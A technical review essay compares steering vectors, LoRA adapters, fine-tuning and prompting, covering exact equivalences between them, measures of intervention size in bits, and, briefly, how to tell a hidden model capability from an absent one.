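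### How far steering can imitate fine-tuning

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, asked when shifting an activation has the same effect as changing the weights of an MLP. In most current models the MLP computes

MLP(h) = W_d·f, where f = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

Here φ is a fixed curved function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A small shift Δh in the input changes the output by about

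W_d·[ s ⊙ (W_g·Δh) + t ⊙ (W_u·Δh) ]

where s and t depend only on h and the original weights. Small changes to the three weight matrices change the output by about

ΔW_d·f + W_d·[ s ⊙ (ΔW_g·h) + t ⊙ (ΔW_u·h) ]

The bracketed parts have the same form. If some shift Δh satisfies W_g·Δh = ΔW_g·h and W_u·Δh = ΔW_u·h, then shifting the activation has the same effect as changing those two matrices. This first-order equivalence ignores terms that grow with the square of the change, so a change ten times larger produces about a hundred times the error.

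The place of the intervention matters because a shift before the MLP has nothing that matches the extra term, ΔW_d·f. Adila and Cooper argue in an earlier essay, *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, that such a shift can't reach any direction outside the span of W_d's columns. This limit may be weak in practice, because W_d usually has several times as many columns as rows and its columns normally span the whole output space. The larger difficulty is probably that the required shift differs at every token and may be too big for the approximation to hold.

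Steering after the MLP can supply the extra term. But a block's output also includes the skip connection, which carries the activation around the MLP and adds it back afterward. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40% to 70% as large as the whole block's output. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the two are added. (Their ratio compares the sizes of activations and not the sizes of the changes that fine-tuning makes, so it supports the choice only loosely.)

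Adding a fixed vector just before that sum gives the same result as adding it just after. Where the vector is added matters only when the shift depends on the input, because the shift can then use only the information available at that point. For example, if W_d is zero, the MLP's output is always zero, so any shift computed from it is constant.

The method adds a shift W₂W₁h at the end of every block, where W₁ and W₂ are thin trained matrices of rank 8. Across six benchmarks of reading, reasoning and arithmetic, it came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average while training about 0.04% as many parameters. The table gives the average differences, in percentage points, for three of the models.

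| Model | LoRA (over 0.4% of parameters) | Input-dependent steering (0.04%) | One trained vector per layer (0.003%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −2.2 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −1.7 | −0.7 | −4.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.8 | −0.9 | −3.4 |

The headline result comes from the middle column and does not apply directly to steering vectors. The shift in that column, W₂W₁h, depends on h, so in the affine formula it is a ΔW rather than a Δb. It is closer to a LoRA update in an unusual place than to a vector added at a fixed strength. The last column covers fixed vectors, but these were trained and applied at every layer, so a single vector made by subtraction would probably do worse.

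Input dependence mattered most on ListOps, a task that asks for the result of nested operations on lists of digits. In the Qwen model, the fixed vectors scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning on this task, and the input-dependent version scored 3.1 points below.

The averages also make the match look closer than it is, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the method lost 2.0 points on one task and gained 1.9 on another. Ignoring signs, the typical difference was about one point rather than 0.2. Without the unmodified models' scores on the same tasks, we can't tell what share of fine-tuning's gain the method recovered.

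Equal accuracy doesn't show that steering reproduced the fine-tune. For any single input, a researcher can subtract the original activation from the fine-tuned one and add the difference to the original, which gives a perfect match. When Adila and Cooper replaced these exact shifts with the best linear rule for predicting them from the activation, the match was no longer perfect. The output probabilities were often further from the fine-tuned model's than those of ReFT, an earlier trained steering method. Yet linear shifts trained directly on the task reached nearly the same accuracy as fine-tuning, probably by changing the activations in a somewhat different way.

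### Functions that only one method can produce

Adila and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of change can express different functions. Suppose a block acts on a single number x, and its MLP returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. The skip connection adds x to that result, so the block outputs 2x for positive inputs and x for negative ones.

| Change | Slope for negative x | Slope for positive x |
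|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed vector | 1 | 2 (the whole graph moves up or down) |
| Fine-tuning the MLP's output weight | 1 | any |
| Multiplying the block's output by β | β | 2β |
| Both of the last two | almost any | almost any |

Fine-tuning can straighten the graph into a line with slope 1, which the multiplication can't do. But fine-tuning doesn't change the skip connection, so it can't change both slopes the way multiplying by one half does. Turning the output into the absolute value of x, with slopes of −1 and 1, requires both fine-tuning and multiplication.

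This limit applies to one block. A full fine-tune also changes attention and the blocks before and after, so it may be able to overcome the limit. The best test is whether training both kinds of change together beats training either one alone. Adila and colleagues found that the two mostly learned the same directions unless constrained to learn different ones. With that constraint, the combination's largest gain over a rank-8 LoRA was 3.8 points, from 84.7% to 88.5%, on yes-or-no reading questions. But a rank-16 LoRA with slightly more parameters than the combination scored 88.4% on the same task. Over nine pairs of model and task, the combination beat the larger LoRA five times, tied once and lost three times. The methods do differ in what they can express, but so far the difference has had little practical value.

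### A prompt as a weight change for one query

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) showed in *Learning without training* that one can delete a prompt, change the weights, and get exactly the same output for a given query, even though the prompt itself leaves every weight alone.

Let W be the first weight matrix in a block's MLP, a the activation that reaches it without the prompt, and a + δ the activation once attention has brought in the prompt's information. The weight change M has to satisfy

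(W + M)a = W(a + δ), which simplifies to M·a = W·δ

The smallest M that does this is

M = (W·δ)·aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is its squared length. M is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA update.

Suppose again that W returns its input unchanged. If a query gives a = (1, 0) and the prompt moves it to (1, 1), then δ = (0, 1), and M is the LoRA update in the first table. Suppose another query gives a = (0, 1), and the same prompt moves that to (1, 1). The first M has no effect on activations perpendicular to (1, 0), so it leaves this activation unchanged, and the second query needs a different M.

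Each token the model generates counts as a new query here, so the equivalent weight change differs from token to token. The theorem therefore doesn't give a way to turn a prompt into one permanent edit. Dherin and colleagues make the same point and note that a single fixed update can't, in general, represent a prompt exactly.

Real blocks have a skip connection, so the exact translation of a prompt into weight changes also adds δ to a bias, much as a steering vector would. Expressing a prompt this way therefore requires both terms of the affine formula, a rank-1 ΔW and a Δb, at every layer. Dherin and colleagues checked this in a ten-layer network trained on simple regression problems, where the prompted version and the version with changed weights agreed to about one part in a million.

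The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because for any nonzero activation and any target, some rank-1 matrix maps one to the other. The result also holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. Computing M requires first running the model with the prompt to find δ, so the formula describes a prompt's effect after the fact and can't be used to predict its strength.

A fixed edit can still work approximately. One matrix can satisfy M·a = W·δ for up to as many queries as the activation has dimensions, provided the queries' activations are linearly independent. For more queries than that, a researcher can choose the matrix that minimizes the total error. Dherin and colleagues did this with up to 100 queries in a one-layer regression network. With more queries, the patched network's answers to new queries came closer to the prompted network's. They did not try it on a language model.

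The need to fit many queries at once may also explain why the rank-1 fine-tune by Skianis and Likas did much worse when the test questions were worded differently, since an edit fitted to one set of activations won't necessarily work on another.

### Matching a prompt inside attention

A prompt and a steering vector can also produce the same result at a single point in the computation. Attention takes a weighted average over earlier tokens. Suppose two tokens each have a weight of 1 and contribute the values 2 and 4, for an average of 3. Adding a prompt token with weight 2 and value 10 raises the average to 6.5. Without the prompt token, changing the second token's weight to 3 and its value to 8 also gives 6.5.

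Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, proved a general version of this. Under mild conditions, some shift to an existing token's activation has the same effect on one attention head's output as adding a prompt token. The shift is specific to the token attending to the context, because another token would weight the same context differently. The same shift also works exactly for a certain family of other activations, and outside that family the error is at most proportional to the distance from it. The family shrinks as the prompt gets longer or as more tokens receive the shift. In a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the errors grew as predicted. Zhu and Zhu have not established an equivalence for the whole model.

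They also derived a conversion between the number of steered tokens and the steering strength. Steering one token can replace steering several if the strength is multiplied by the total attention on all of them divided by the attention on that one. For example, if five tokens receive equal attention, a strength of 0.1 at each corresponds to 0.5 at one. Of the strengths they tested, the predicted one matched the attention output most closely. But they chose the strengths for their behavioral experiments by measuring behavior, because repeated steering also changes later activations in ways the formula doesn't include.

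Converting a steering vector back into a prompt is harder. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as a steered model. A limited context length allows only finitely many prompts, so their activations are isolated points in a continuous space, and steering nearly always shifts activations to a point that no prompt produces. In experiments on three open models, the activations from the tested prompts were also far from the steered ones.

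This doesn't rule out an exchange rate, because exchange rates concern behavior, which can match even when activations differ. For example, two paraphrases of a request often get the same answer, even though different prompts almost never produce identical activations, an earlier result that the proof builds on.

### Training a model so that one step replaces a prompt

In *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025) tried to train Llama 3.2 1B to learn as much from one gradient step on a passage as from reading the passage in its prompt.

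In each round of training, the model took one training step on a passage and then answered a question without seeing the passage. The training then adjusted the starting weights so that the next single step would bring this answer closer to the one the original model gave with the passage in its prompt. The table shows percent accuracy on SQuAD, which has questions about short passages, and WikiText, where the task is to continue an article.

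| Method | SQuAD | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 87.7 | 43.0 |
| One step, ordinary model | 47.3 | 29.1 |
| One step, specially trained model | 58.6 | 37.2 |
| One LoRA step, specially trained model | 72.0 | 38.3 |

(For these figures the team trained toward the correct answers instead of the prompted model's answers. The two versions gave very similar results.)

The special training closed 28% of the gap to prompting on SQuAD and 58% on WikiText, or 61% and 66% with a LoRA step. Zhang and colleagues suspect that restricting the step to low rank helped because the SQuAD data were limited. On invented facts, the model did very well when the test question kept the order of the training sentence. It improved less when the question reversed the order, such as asking who was first on Mars after training on a sentence that gave the person's name first.

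The skill was also narrow. A model trained to absorb one SQuAD passage scored 57.2% after a gradient step on one passage, 46.3% after four passages and 39.6% after sixteen, which is below the ordinary model's 42.6%. Training on WikiText raised the SQuAD score by only half a point. Gradient steps on different passages seem to interfere with each other, whereas a prompt can list several passages.

A single step can therefore carry a good part of a prompt's information, but only in a model whose starting weights were prepared for that kind of text. An exchange rate measured on the prepared model wouldn't apply to the original Llama.

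### Why one strength can't reproduce a prompt

A prompt shifts a model's activations more at some tokens than at others. *Steer Like the LLM* measures this by taking an answer that a model wrote with the prompt, running the same answer through the model without the prompt, and subtracting one set of activations from the other at each token.

With a prompt for sycophancy, the difference was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could turn toward or away from flattery, but close to zero at many other tokens. A steering vector with constant strength is therefore too strong for some tokens or too weak for others.

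To imitate the prompt, the method trains a rule that adds this to each activation a:

α·max(0, w·a + c)·z

Here z is a steering vector, α is an overall strength, and training chooses w and c so that the middle factor is large at the right tokens. When that factor is positive, the expression equals a rank-1 weight change plus a fixed vector. The exact translation by Dherin and colleagues has the same form, but here one fixed rule must work for every token and question.

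The next table shows the effect of varying the steering strength separately from the effect of steering at more layers. All four steering methods were trained to imitate prompted activations. The scores are averages across three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), measured at the same level of coherence as prompting.

| Model | One layer, constant | One layer, varies by token | All layers, constant | All layers, varies by token | Prompt |
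|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

When steering acted at a single layer, varying its strength by token added 9 to 25 points. When it acted at every layer, varying the strength made little difference, and constant strength did better in the smallest model. Later layers apparently redistribute constant steering toward the tokens where a prompt would have acted. For these traits, steering at every layer mattered more than varying the strength.

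Steering also closely imitated the prompt's effect on the model's activations. In the smallest Llama, from layer 10 onward, all-layer steering with varying strength matched the original prompt's activations more closely than a reworded sycophancy prompt did.

Instructions about format were harder. Across twelve kinds of format instruction, Gemma-2-9B produced the right format 13.4% of the time when steered with a constant vector at one layer, barely above the 11.4% with neither steering nor an instruction. Varying the vector's strength by token raised this to 66.1%, still well below the 85.7% with a prompt.

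Part of the reason is that five of the twelve kinds of instruction take a value, such as the number of sections in the answer. A vector trained on "use several sections" can't specify three sections. When *Steer Like the LLM* left out those five kinds, all-layer steering beat prompting in three of four models. But for several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, which suggests the prompt acts along more than one direction.

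### From an equivalence to an exchange rate

An exchange rate between two interventions requires a fixed amount of each and evidence that their effects match on inputs not used to build either one. The results above vary widely in how well they meet this standard.

| Equivalence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Steering vector and bias change | An exact one-to-one rate, if both act at the same tokens |
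| LoRA update and fixed vector | A rate only for inputs on which the LoRA update's shift is nearly constant |
| Input-dependent steering and full fine-tuning | Measured matches in average accuracy on six benchmarks, with no rate for fixed vectors |
| Steering trained to imitate a prompt | Measured matches for three traits, but not for instructions that take a value |
| One gradient step and a passage in the prompt | A partial match in a specially prepared model |
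| Prompt and rank-1 change for one query | Only that a match exists, since the change differs at every token |
| Prompt token and shifted token in one attention head | Only that a match exists locally |

An exchange rate needs dose-response curves, but even the measured matches are mostly single points. Bigelow and colleagues' formula for examples and steering strength comes from dose-response curves, so it remains the better guide.

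The existence results suggest that a fixed edit meant to replace a prompt should include both a low-rank weight change and a vector, probably at every layer. A researcher could test this by fitting such an edit to prompts with 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples and scoring each version on new questions in several wordings. The scores would show how many examples the edit can replace before it stops working.

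## Counting every intervention in bits

Exact translations between interventions work only in narrow cases, but we can measure the size of every intervention in bits. A prompt, a steering vector and an adapter (such as the two matrices of a LoRA update) can each be saved as a file, whose length gives the number of bits.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task, given a model, as

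C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it can use θ

Here T is a set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, δ is the target score, and θ is the model's weights, which the program can use without adding to its length. The program has to contain everything else, including any prompt, training data or adapter and the code that applies it. If the task is school mathematics and δ is 90%, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that gets 90% of the problems right using that model.

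The team wanted to settle a dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly everything in its original training and that later training only brings it out. Supporters had pointed to fine-tunes on a thousand examples, adapters with few parameters, and well-designed prompts. All of these are short programs, so the team can compare them by length in bits. They plot the best score they can find at each length rather than setting a cutoff for "short".

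### Counting a prompt, a training set and an adapter

A program that uses a prompt stores it in compressed form, using arithmetic coding with the model's own token probabilities. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. When the program runs, it uses the same model to decompress the prompt and places it before each question. Some prompts contained only worked examples, and others added an explanation of the task.

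A program that fine-tunes on a subset of examples stores them in the same way, one batch at a time. It recovers a batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to recover the next. The team tried subsets of 8 to 32,768 examples. A program that uses an adapter stores the trained weights directly, at 16 bits each. A variant called Bayesian-LoRA makes the file smaller by also learning the precision and rank each matrix needs.

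The Python script counts too, but the libraries it imports do not. The team admits that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a whole program in a library.

Every length measured this way is an upper bound. No general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so a shorter program than the one measured may exist. The rank-1 fine-tune by Skianis and Likas, for example, has about 5,800 trained numbers, or roughly 93,000 bits. But it was trained on only sixteen word pairs, so a program could instead store those pairs and a script that repeats the training. At an assumed ten bits per word, the pairs take 320 bits. Even if the script takes several thousand more, this program is less than a tenth as long and produces the same fine-tune.

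Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by storing a few training examples together with a trained weight for each update the examples produce. It didn't help, and they can't tell whether their curves are already close to the minimum or the idea was poor.

### What the curves show

The experiments used SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 and 32 billion). The main results are for versions of these models that had completed only the first stage of training and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The tasks were GSM8K (school mathematics problems), translation from English to French, and IFEval, which checks whether outputs follow rules such as "use only lowercase".

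Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as many. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. The best scores on IFEval took slightly more than ten million bits.

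Most of the 4,358 bits are probably script. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, which would leave about 650 for the compressed prompt. Even running the untouched model takes a script of 2,952 bits. The team proves that switching to another programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount. That amount hardly matters for an adapter of several megabytes, but it can be larger than a short prompt. Comparisons of short interventions should therefore report the script's length separately.

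Prompts gave the best scores at the shortest lengths, small training sets at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. Even a rank-1 adapter applied to every layer takes many bits to store, regardless of how much it learned in training. But an adapter can be trained on the full training set, which for mathematics had 395,000 examples.

Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, greatly changed the curves. Before post-training, Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best mathematics score. Afterward, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits had little effect. SmolLM3's best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and a short program was also enough to reach it. This is partly because both models' post-training data included material for these two tests. A length in bits, like an exchange rate in examples,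 therefore applies only to one version of a model.

Before post-training, SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only at about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all three billion weights. This figure is an upper bound and may be very loose. The entire mathematics dataset compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that included the data and repeated the training could be more than a thousand times shorter, if it reproduced the same run.

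### A steering vector on the same scale

Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't test steering vectors, but their rule for adapters also works for these vectors. The lengths in this table were calculated from that rule, not measured.

| Intervention | Numbers stored | Bits at 16 per number |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 65,536 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 65,536 | 1,048,576 |
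| A steering vector at each of 32 layers | 131,072 | 2,097,152 |
| Every weight of an eight-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 128 billion |

The choice of layer and the steering strength add about 20 bits. By this count, a steering vector takes about a hundred times as many bits as the 650-bit prompt.

A vector made by subtraction may have a much shorter description, because a program can store the contrasting texts and compute the vector from them. Panickssery and colleagues used two copies of each question that differ only in the final answer letter, so the second copy adds almost no bits. If a question takes 150 bits, fifty pairs take about 7,500. A vector trained on thousands of examples can't be described this briefly unless its training data compress well.

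An intervention's length in bits is only useful together with a score. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer with reinforcement learning, a method that here makes the model's correct solutions more likely. The vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 74.2% for a rank-4 LoRA and 76.5% for full fine-tuning. The vectors take about two million bits to store and produced 92% of the gain from full fine-tuning, whose update takes 128 billion bits.

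The starting score of 1.1% exaggerates the improvement, because an answer counted only if it was in a particular box format, which a model without instruction training rarely uses unasked. The instruction-trained version of the same model started at 66.0%, and both the vectors and full fine-tuning raised it to 87.2%. Training a vector at just one layer may be enough for much of the effect. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a single trained vector recovered a substantial part of full fine-tuning's gain, and this worked at many different layers.

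### Thirteen numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made adapters far shorter than any of these. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the main directions of each weight matrix and mixes them using fixed random matrices. Training sets only the coefficients of the mixture, which many layers can share. A program can regenerate the random matrices from a seed, so it has to store only the coefficients.

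Reinforcement learning with 13 coefficients, or 208 bits, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised training on written solutions reached 83% with the same number. With 120 coefficients, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised training reached 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised training the model has to absorb every detail of the written solutions, relevant or not, while a reward shows only which answers were right.

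An adapter can therefore be shorter than a compressed prompt. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that prompts were shortest and adapters longest, but that order depends partly on which adapters they tried.

The size of the gain is less certain than the number of bits used to produce it. A second table in the same paper lists a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the untrained model, taken from another team's evaluation, and 91.8% with 13 coefficients. From that baseline, the gain is less than four points, so much of the original fifteen may come from the prompt format or the scoring method. Harder tests give clearer evidence. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 coefficients and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning.

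Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in their original training. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved when fewer than five parameters were trained. A short program suggests that the model already had most of the ability, though excess description length and random-parameter training test this more directly.

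### Equal lengths, unequal effects

If bits measured leverage, two adapters of the same length would have about the same effect. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) tested this by training steering vectors and LoRA updates with exactly 100,352 numbers each, or about 1.6 million bits. They trained both with the same reinforcement learning method, which rewarded the model's own most frequent answer. The table shows percent accuracy.

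| Test and model | Untrained | LoRA | Steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.0 | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| AI2D (diagrams), Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.6 | 75.3 | 78.3 |
| LogicVista (visual logic), Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.5 | 35.9 | 43.4 |

The steering vectors scored higher each time, by between 0.7 and 7.5 points, and LoRA made the model worse at visual logic. For MATH-500, training used the same 500 questions as the test, but without their answers. The vectors also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on 4,500 other problems from 46.3% to 70.9%.

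Vakada and colleagues explain such differences by how much of the gradient each adapter can follow. The gradient is the direction in which changing all the weights would raise the reward fastest. An adapter can follow only the part of it that lies in directions the adapter can reach, and the squared length of that part limits how much a small step is guaranteed to help. Across nine single-layer vectors of identical size, this quantity varied by orders of magnitude, and its rank correlation with how well each vector trained was 0.92. Nine is a small sample, but the vectors all have the same length in bits, so length in bits can't explain any of the variation.

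### Stored size and information used

A file can also be much larger than the information in it. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much information adapters hold by training them to memorize random text (*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*). Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 equally likely ones. Each token therefore carried 11 bits, and a sequence carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits, with no patterns that would allow a shorter encoding. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter must hold 404 bits about it. They added up these savings and increased the number of sequences until the total stopped rising.

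| What they trained (on a model with 2.2 million parameters) | Bits held per trained number |
|---|---|
| All weights | 3.95 |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 3.40 |
| LoRA, MLP matrices only | 3.06 |
| LoRA, attention matrices only | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning (trained vectors in place of prompt tokens) | 0.19 |

The last three adapters have nearly the same number of parameters, so capacity depends on where the parameters are placed as well as how many there are. Rank-1 adapters on two larger Qwen models held 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. If those rates hold for the rank-8 LoRA in the earlier table, its million bits of storage can hold roughly 130,000 to 220,000 bits of information. These are lower bounds, since the totals were still rising slowly when training stopped. Tan and colleagues didn't test steering vectors.

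Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than this capacity. The team trained a rank-4 adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, which raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 77% to about 94%. The adapter has 2.2 million numbers, which take up 35 million bits at 16 bits each. To estimate how much of this held information specific to the training examples, the team measured how much more the adapter shortened the encoding of its training answers than that of comparable new ones, correcting for differences between the two sets. The estimate was about 193 bits after supervised training and about 57 after reinforcement learning.

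Those two figures leave out whatever the adapter learned about addition in general or about the answer format, so they don't estimate the length of the shortest program. They are also small enough for noise to matter, since the correction for supervised training alone had a standard deviation of 36 bits. But even if the correction were many times larger, the file size would still be a very poor guide to what this fine-tune learned from its examples.

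### A law for context and weights

Program length measures what an intervention costs. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, use bits to measure what it gains. They take a set of data that someone can either place in the prompt or use for fine-tuning, and ask how many fewer bits the model then needs to encode the answers to new queries. For both methods, the average saving is

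bits saved = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

"Bits stored" means the information that the model's memory of the data carries about the new answer, not a file size. With a prompt, the memory is the processed text that later tokens can attend to, and with a fine-tune it is the new weights. Prior repair is the number of bits saved by correcting the model's general expectations about answers, before it considers the particular query. Decoding loss is how far the model's predictions fall short of the best its memory allows.

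Suppose a task has four equally common labels, and the untouched model gives each a probability of 1/16, with the rest going to other words. Encoding the right label then takes 4 bits. Learning that only these four labels occur would cut this to 2 bits, so prior repair saves 2 bits. Learning the exact rule for choosing the label would save the other 2, which are the bits stored. If the prompted model gives the right label a probability of 1/2, the prompt has saved 3 bits, and the remaining 1 bit is the decoding loss.

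Examples with random labels contain no rule linking inputs to labels, but in this case they could still save up to 2 bits by showing which labels exist. Chlon and Huang use this saving to explain an earlier finding that such examples often help.

The proof takes one line. Let p₀ be the untouched model's probability for the answer, p₁ the probability after the intervention, P the true frequency of the answer, and P_Z its true probability given the memory. Then

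log(p₁/p₀) = log(P_Z/P) + log(P/p₀) − log(P_Z/p₁)

and the averages of the three terms on the right are the three parts of the law. The P and P_Z cancel, so the law is an accounting identity that holds for any model. It requires only that the memory be built from the data and not from the answers to the test queries. A steering vector computed from example pairs meets that condition too, although Chlon and Huang test only prompts and trained models.

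### When the law picks a winner

The law becomes useful once we have an upper bound on each method's gain. A prompt's gain is at most prior repair plus the information in the examples that fit in the context window. A fine-tune's gain is at most prior repair plus the smaller of the information in all the examples and the capacity of its trained parameters. If one method's measured gain exceeds the other's upper bound, it beats every version of the other method, including those nobody has tried.

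Chlon and Huang checked this on a transformer with 104,194 parameters that solves simple regression problems, where they could calculate every term. With sixteen examples in its window, the model saved 6.8 to 7.3 bits per query. An adapter that stores 4 bits can save at most 4.37 bits, including prior repair, so it can't match the sixteen examples no matter how much training data it gets. A full fine-tune on 256 or more examples, however, saved more than the sixteen-example window could.

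The rule gave a verdict in 25 of 64 comparisons on this model and in 36 of 96 on three other networks, one for tables of data and two for three-dimensional shapes and scenes. Every verdict agreed with the measured winner. This is reassuring but expected, because the ceilings are mathematically proven and only sampling error could produce a wrong verdict. However, the rule gave no verdict in about three out of five comparisons.

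It would probably give even fewer answers for a large language model, because the ceilings depend on information terms that nobody knows for ordinary text. A result in favor of prompting also requires an adapter with less capacity than the information the prompt carries about the query. A LoRA that can hold 130,000 bits will almost never meet that condition when the answer is a sentence long. A result in favor of fine-tuning requires more data than fits in the context window, and modern windows are long.

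When the terms are unknown, Chlon and Huang offer a test that works like a series of bets. The experimenter starts with a stake of 1 and, on each new query, bets part of it that one chosen method will encode the answer in fewer bits than the other. If that method has no real advantage, the chance that the stake ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The experimenter runs one such test for each of the two methods and can stop as soon as either stake reaches 40.

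One study compared prompting and fine-tuning on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in 32 settings with 2,000 sequences of queries each. The test identified the better method in 61,948 of the 64,000 sequences, chose the worse one in 4, and was inconclusive in the rest. This is good evidence that the test rarely errs, but it covers only 32 comparisons on one small model. The method that needs fewer bits may also be less accurate. On one table of data, a model that learned from examples in its context needed 0.61 bits per label and a trained model needed 0.81, but the trained model got slightly more labels right.

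The same framework gives a lower bound on length, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method can't provide. Chlon and Huang gave GPT-2 tables of four facts, each with one of eight possible words, so a table holds 12 bits. GPT-2's answers reflected only 5.14 of those bits. So any fixed replacement for the prompt, whether an adapter or a shorter text, must store at least 5.14 bits about the table, on average, to produce the same pattern of answers.

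### Bits are not effort

Program length measures only the final program, not the work of finding it, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge. An adapter trained on 395,000 examples therefore has the same program length as one of equal size trained on ten.

The 208-bit adapter is an extreme case in which length is a fair measure of how easily people can share a change but a poor measure of how hard it is to discover. Its thirteen numbers fit in a text message, but the search for them used about 1.9 million sampled solutions. For each adapter size, Morris and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems, with three passes and four sampled solutions per problem in each pass, which makes 90,000 solutions per run. They did 21 runs, one for each combination of seven learning rates and three seeds.

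One search method can also easily find a short program that another method can't. Tan and colleagues hid random two-digit codes in a training set, each containing 6.6 bits of information. Supervised training stored 92% of this information. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model almost never guessed a code correctly and so was almost never rewarded. For one group of codes, at most ten of the 1,536 answers sampled per code were right.

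The scale also leaves out compute. In a test of GPT-2's recall of a 512-token passage, fine-tunes with one or four passes over the text needed 2.9 to 6.6 bits per token, and the prompt needed 0.6 to 1.9. A fine-tune with sixteen passes needed only 0.2 to 0.4, although longer training doesn't make the file larger. Extra compute can also replace training. In experiments by Vakada and colleagues, sampling several answers and keeping the most common one raised Qwen2.5-7B from 45.9% to 73.4% on MATH-500 without training any parameters. This adds only a few lines to the script, but each question takes several times as much compute to answer.

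Access can reverse the ranking, because someone limited to a chat window can use a 10,000-bit prompt but not a 208-bit adapter. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using task complexity to judge the release of model weights, which removes this limit. For a hosted model, the shortest program has to be one that the provider's interface accepts.

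## Telling a hidden ability from an absent one

When a model fails a test, the score doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability or only fails to display it. Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of hacking exercises, and 60% after fine-tuning on twenty worked solutions. These scores don't show whether the training revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The difference matters because someone else may need only the right prompt to bring out a hidden ability, but would need suitable data and training to teach a missing one.

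In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define a model as exhibiting an ability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the ability if some reasonable prompt makes it do so. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. When testing whether a model can translate French words, it is reasonable to tell it to act as a professional translator, but not to give it a French-English dictionary.

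By this definition, it is very hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because the right prompt may be one that nobody has tried. The definition also excludes an ability that appears only after fine-tuning, even if a single training example brings it out, though other researchers would call that ability latent. The dispute over whether fine-tuning reveals or teaches an ability is therefore partly about words, and it helps to measure how much training the change took.

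### Training a handful of parameters

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, trained small numbers of randomly chosen parameters and compared the results with full fine-tuning. If a model scores 20% before fine-tuning and 80% after full fine-tuning, a run that reaches 50% has recovered half of the gap. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters increased, across several kinds of task and several model families and sizes.

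At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. Training can't have added more information than that to the model, so the model probably already had nearly everything it needed for that half of the gap. Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter adapter supports the same argument.

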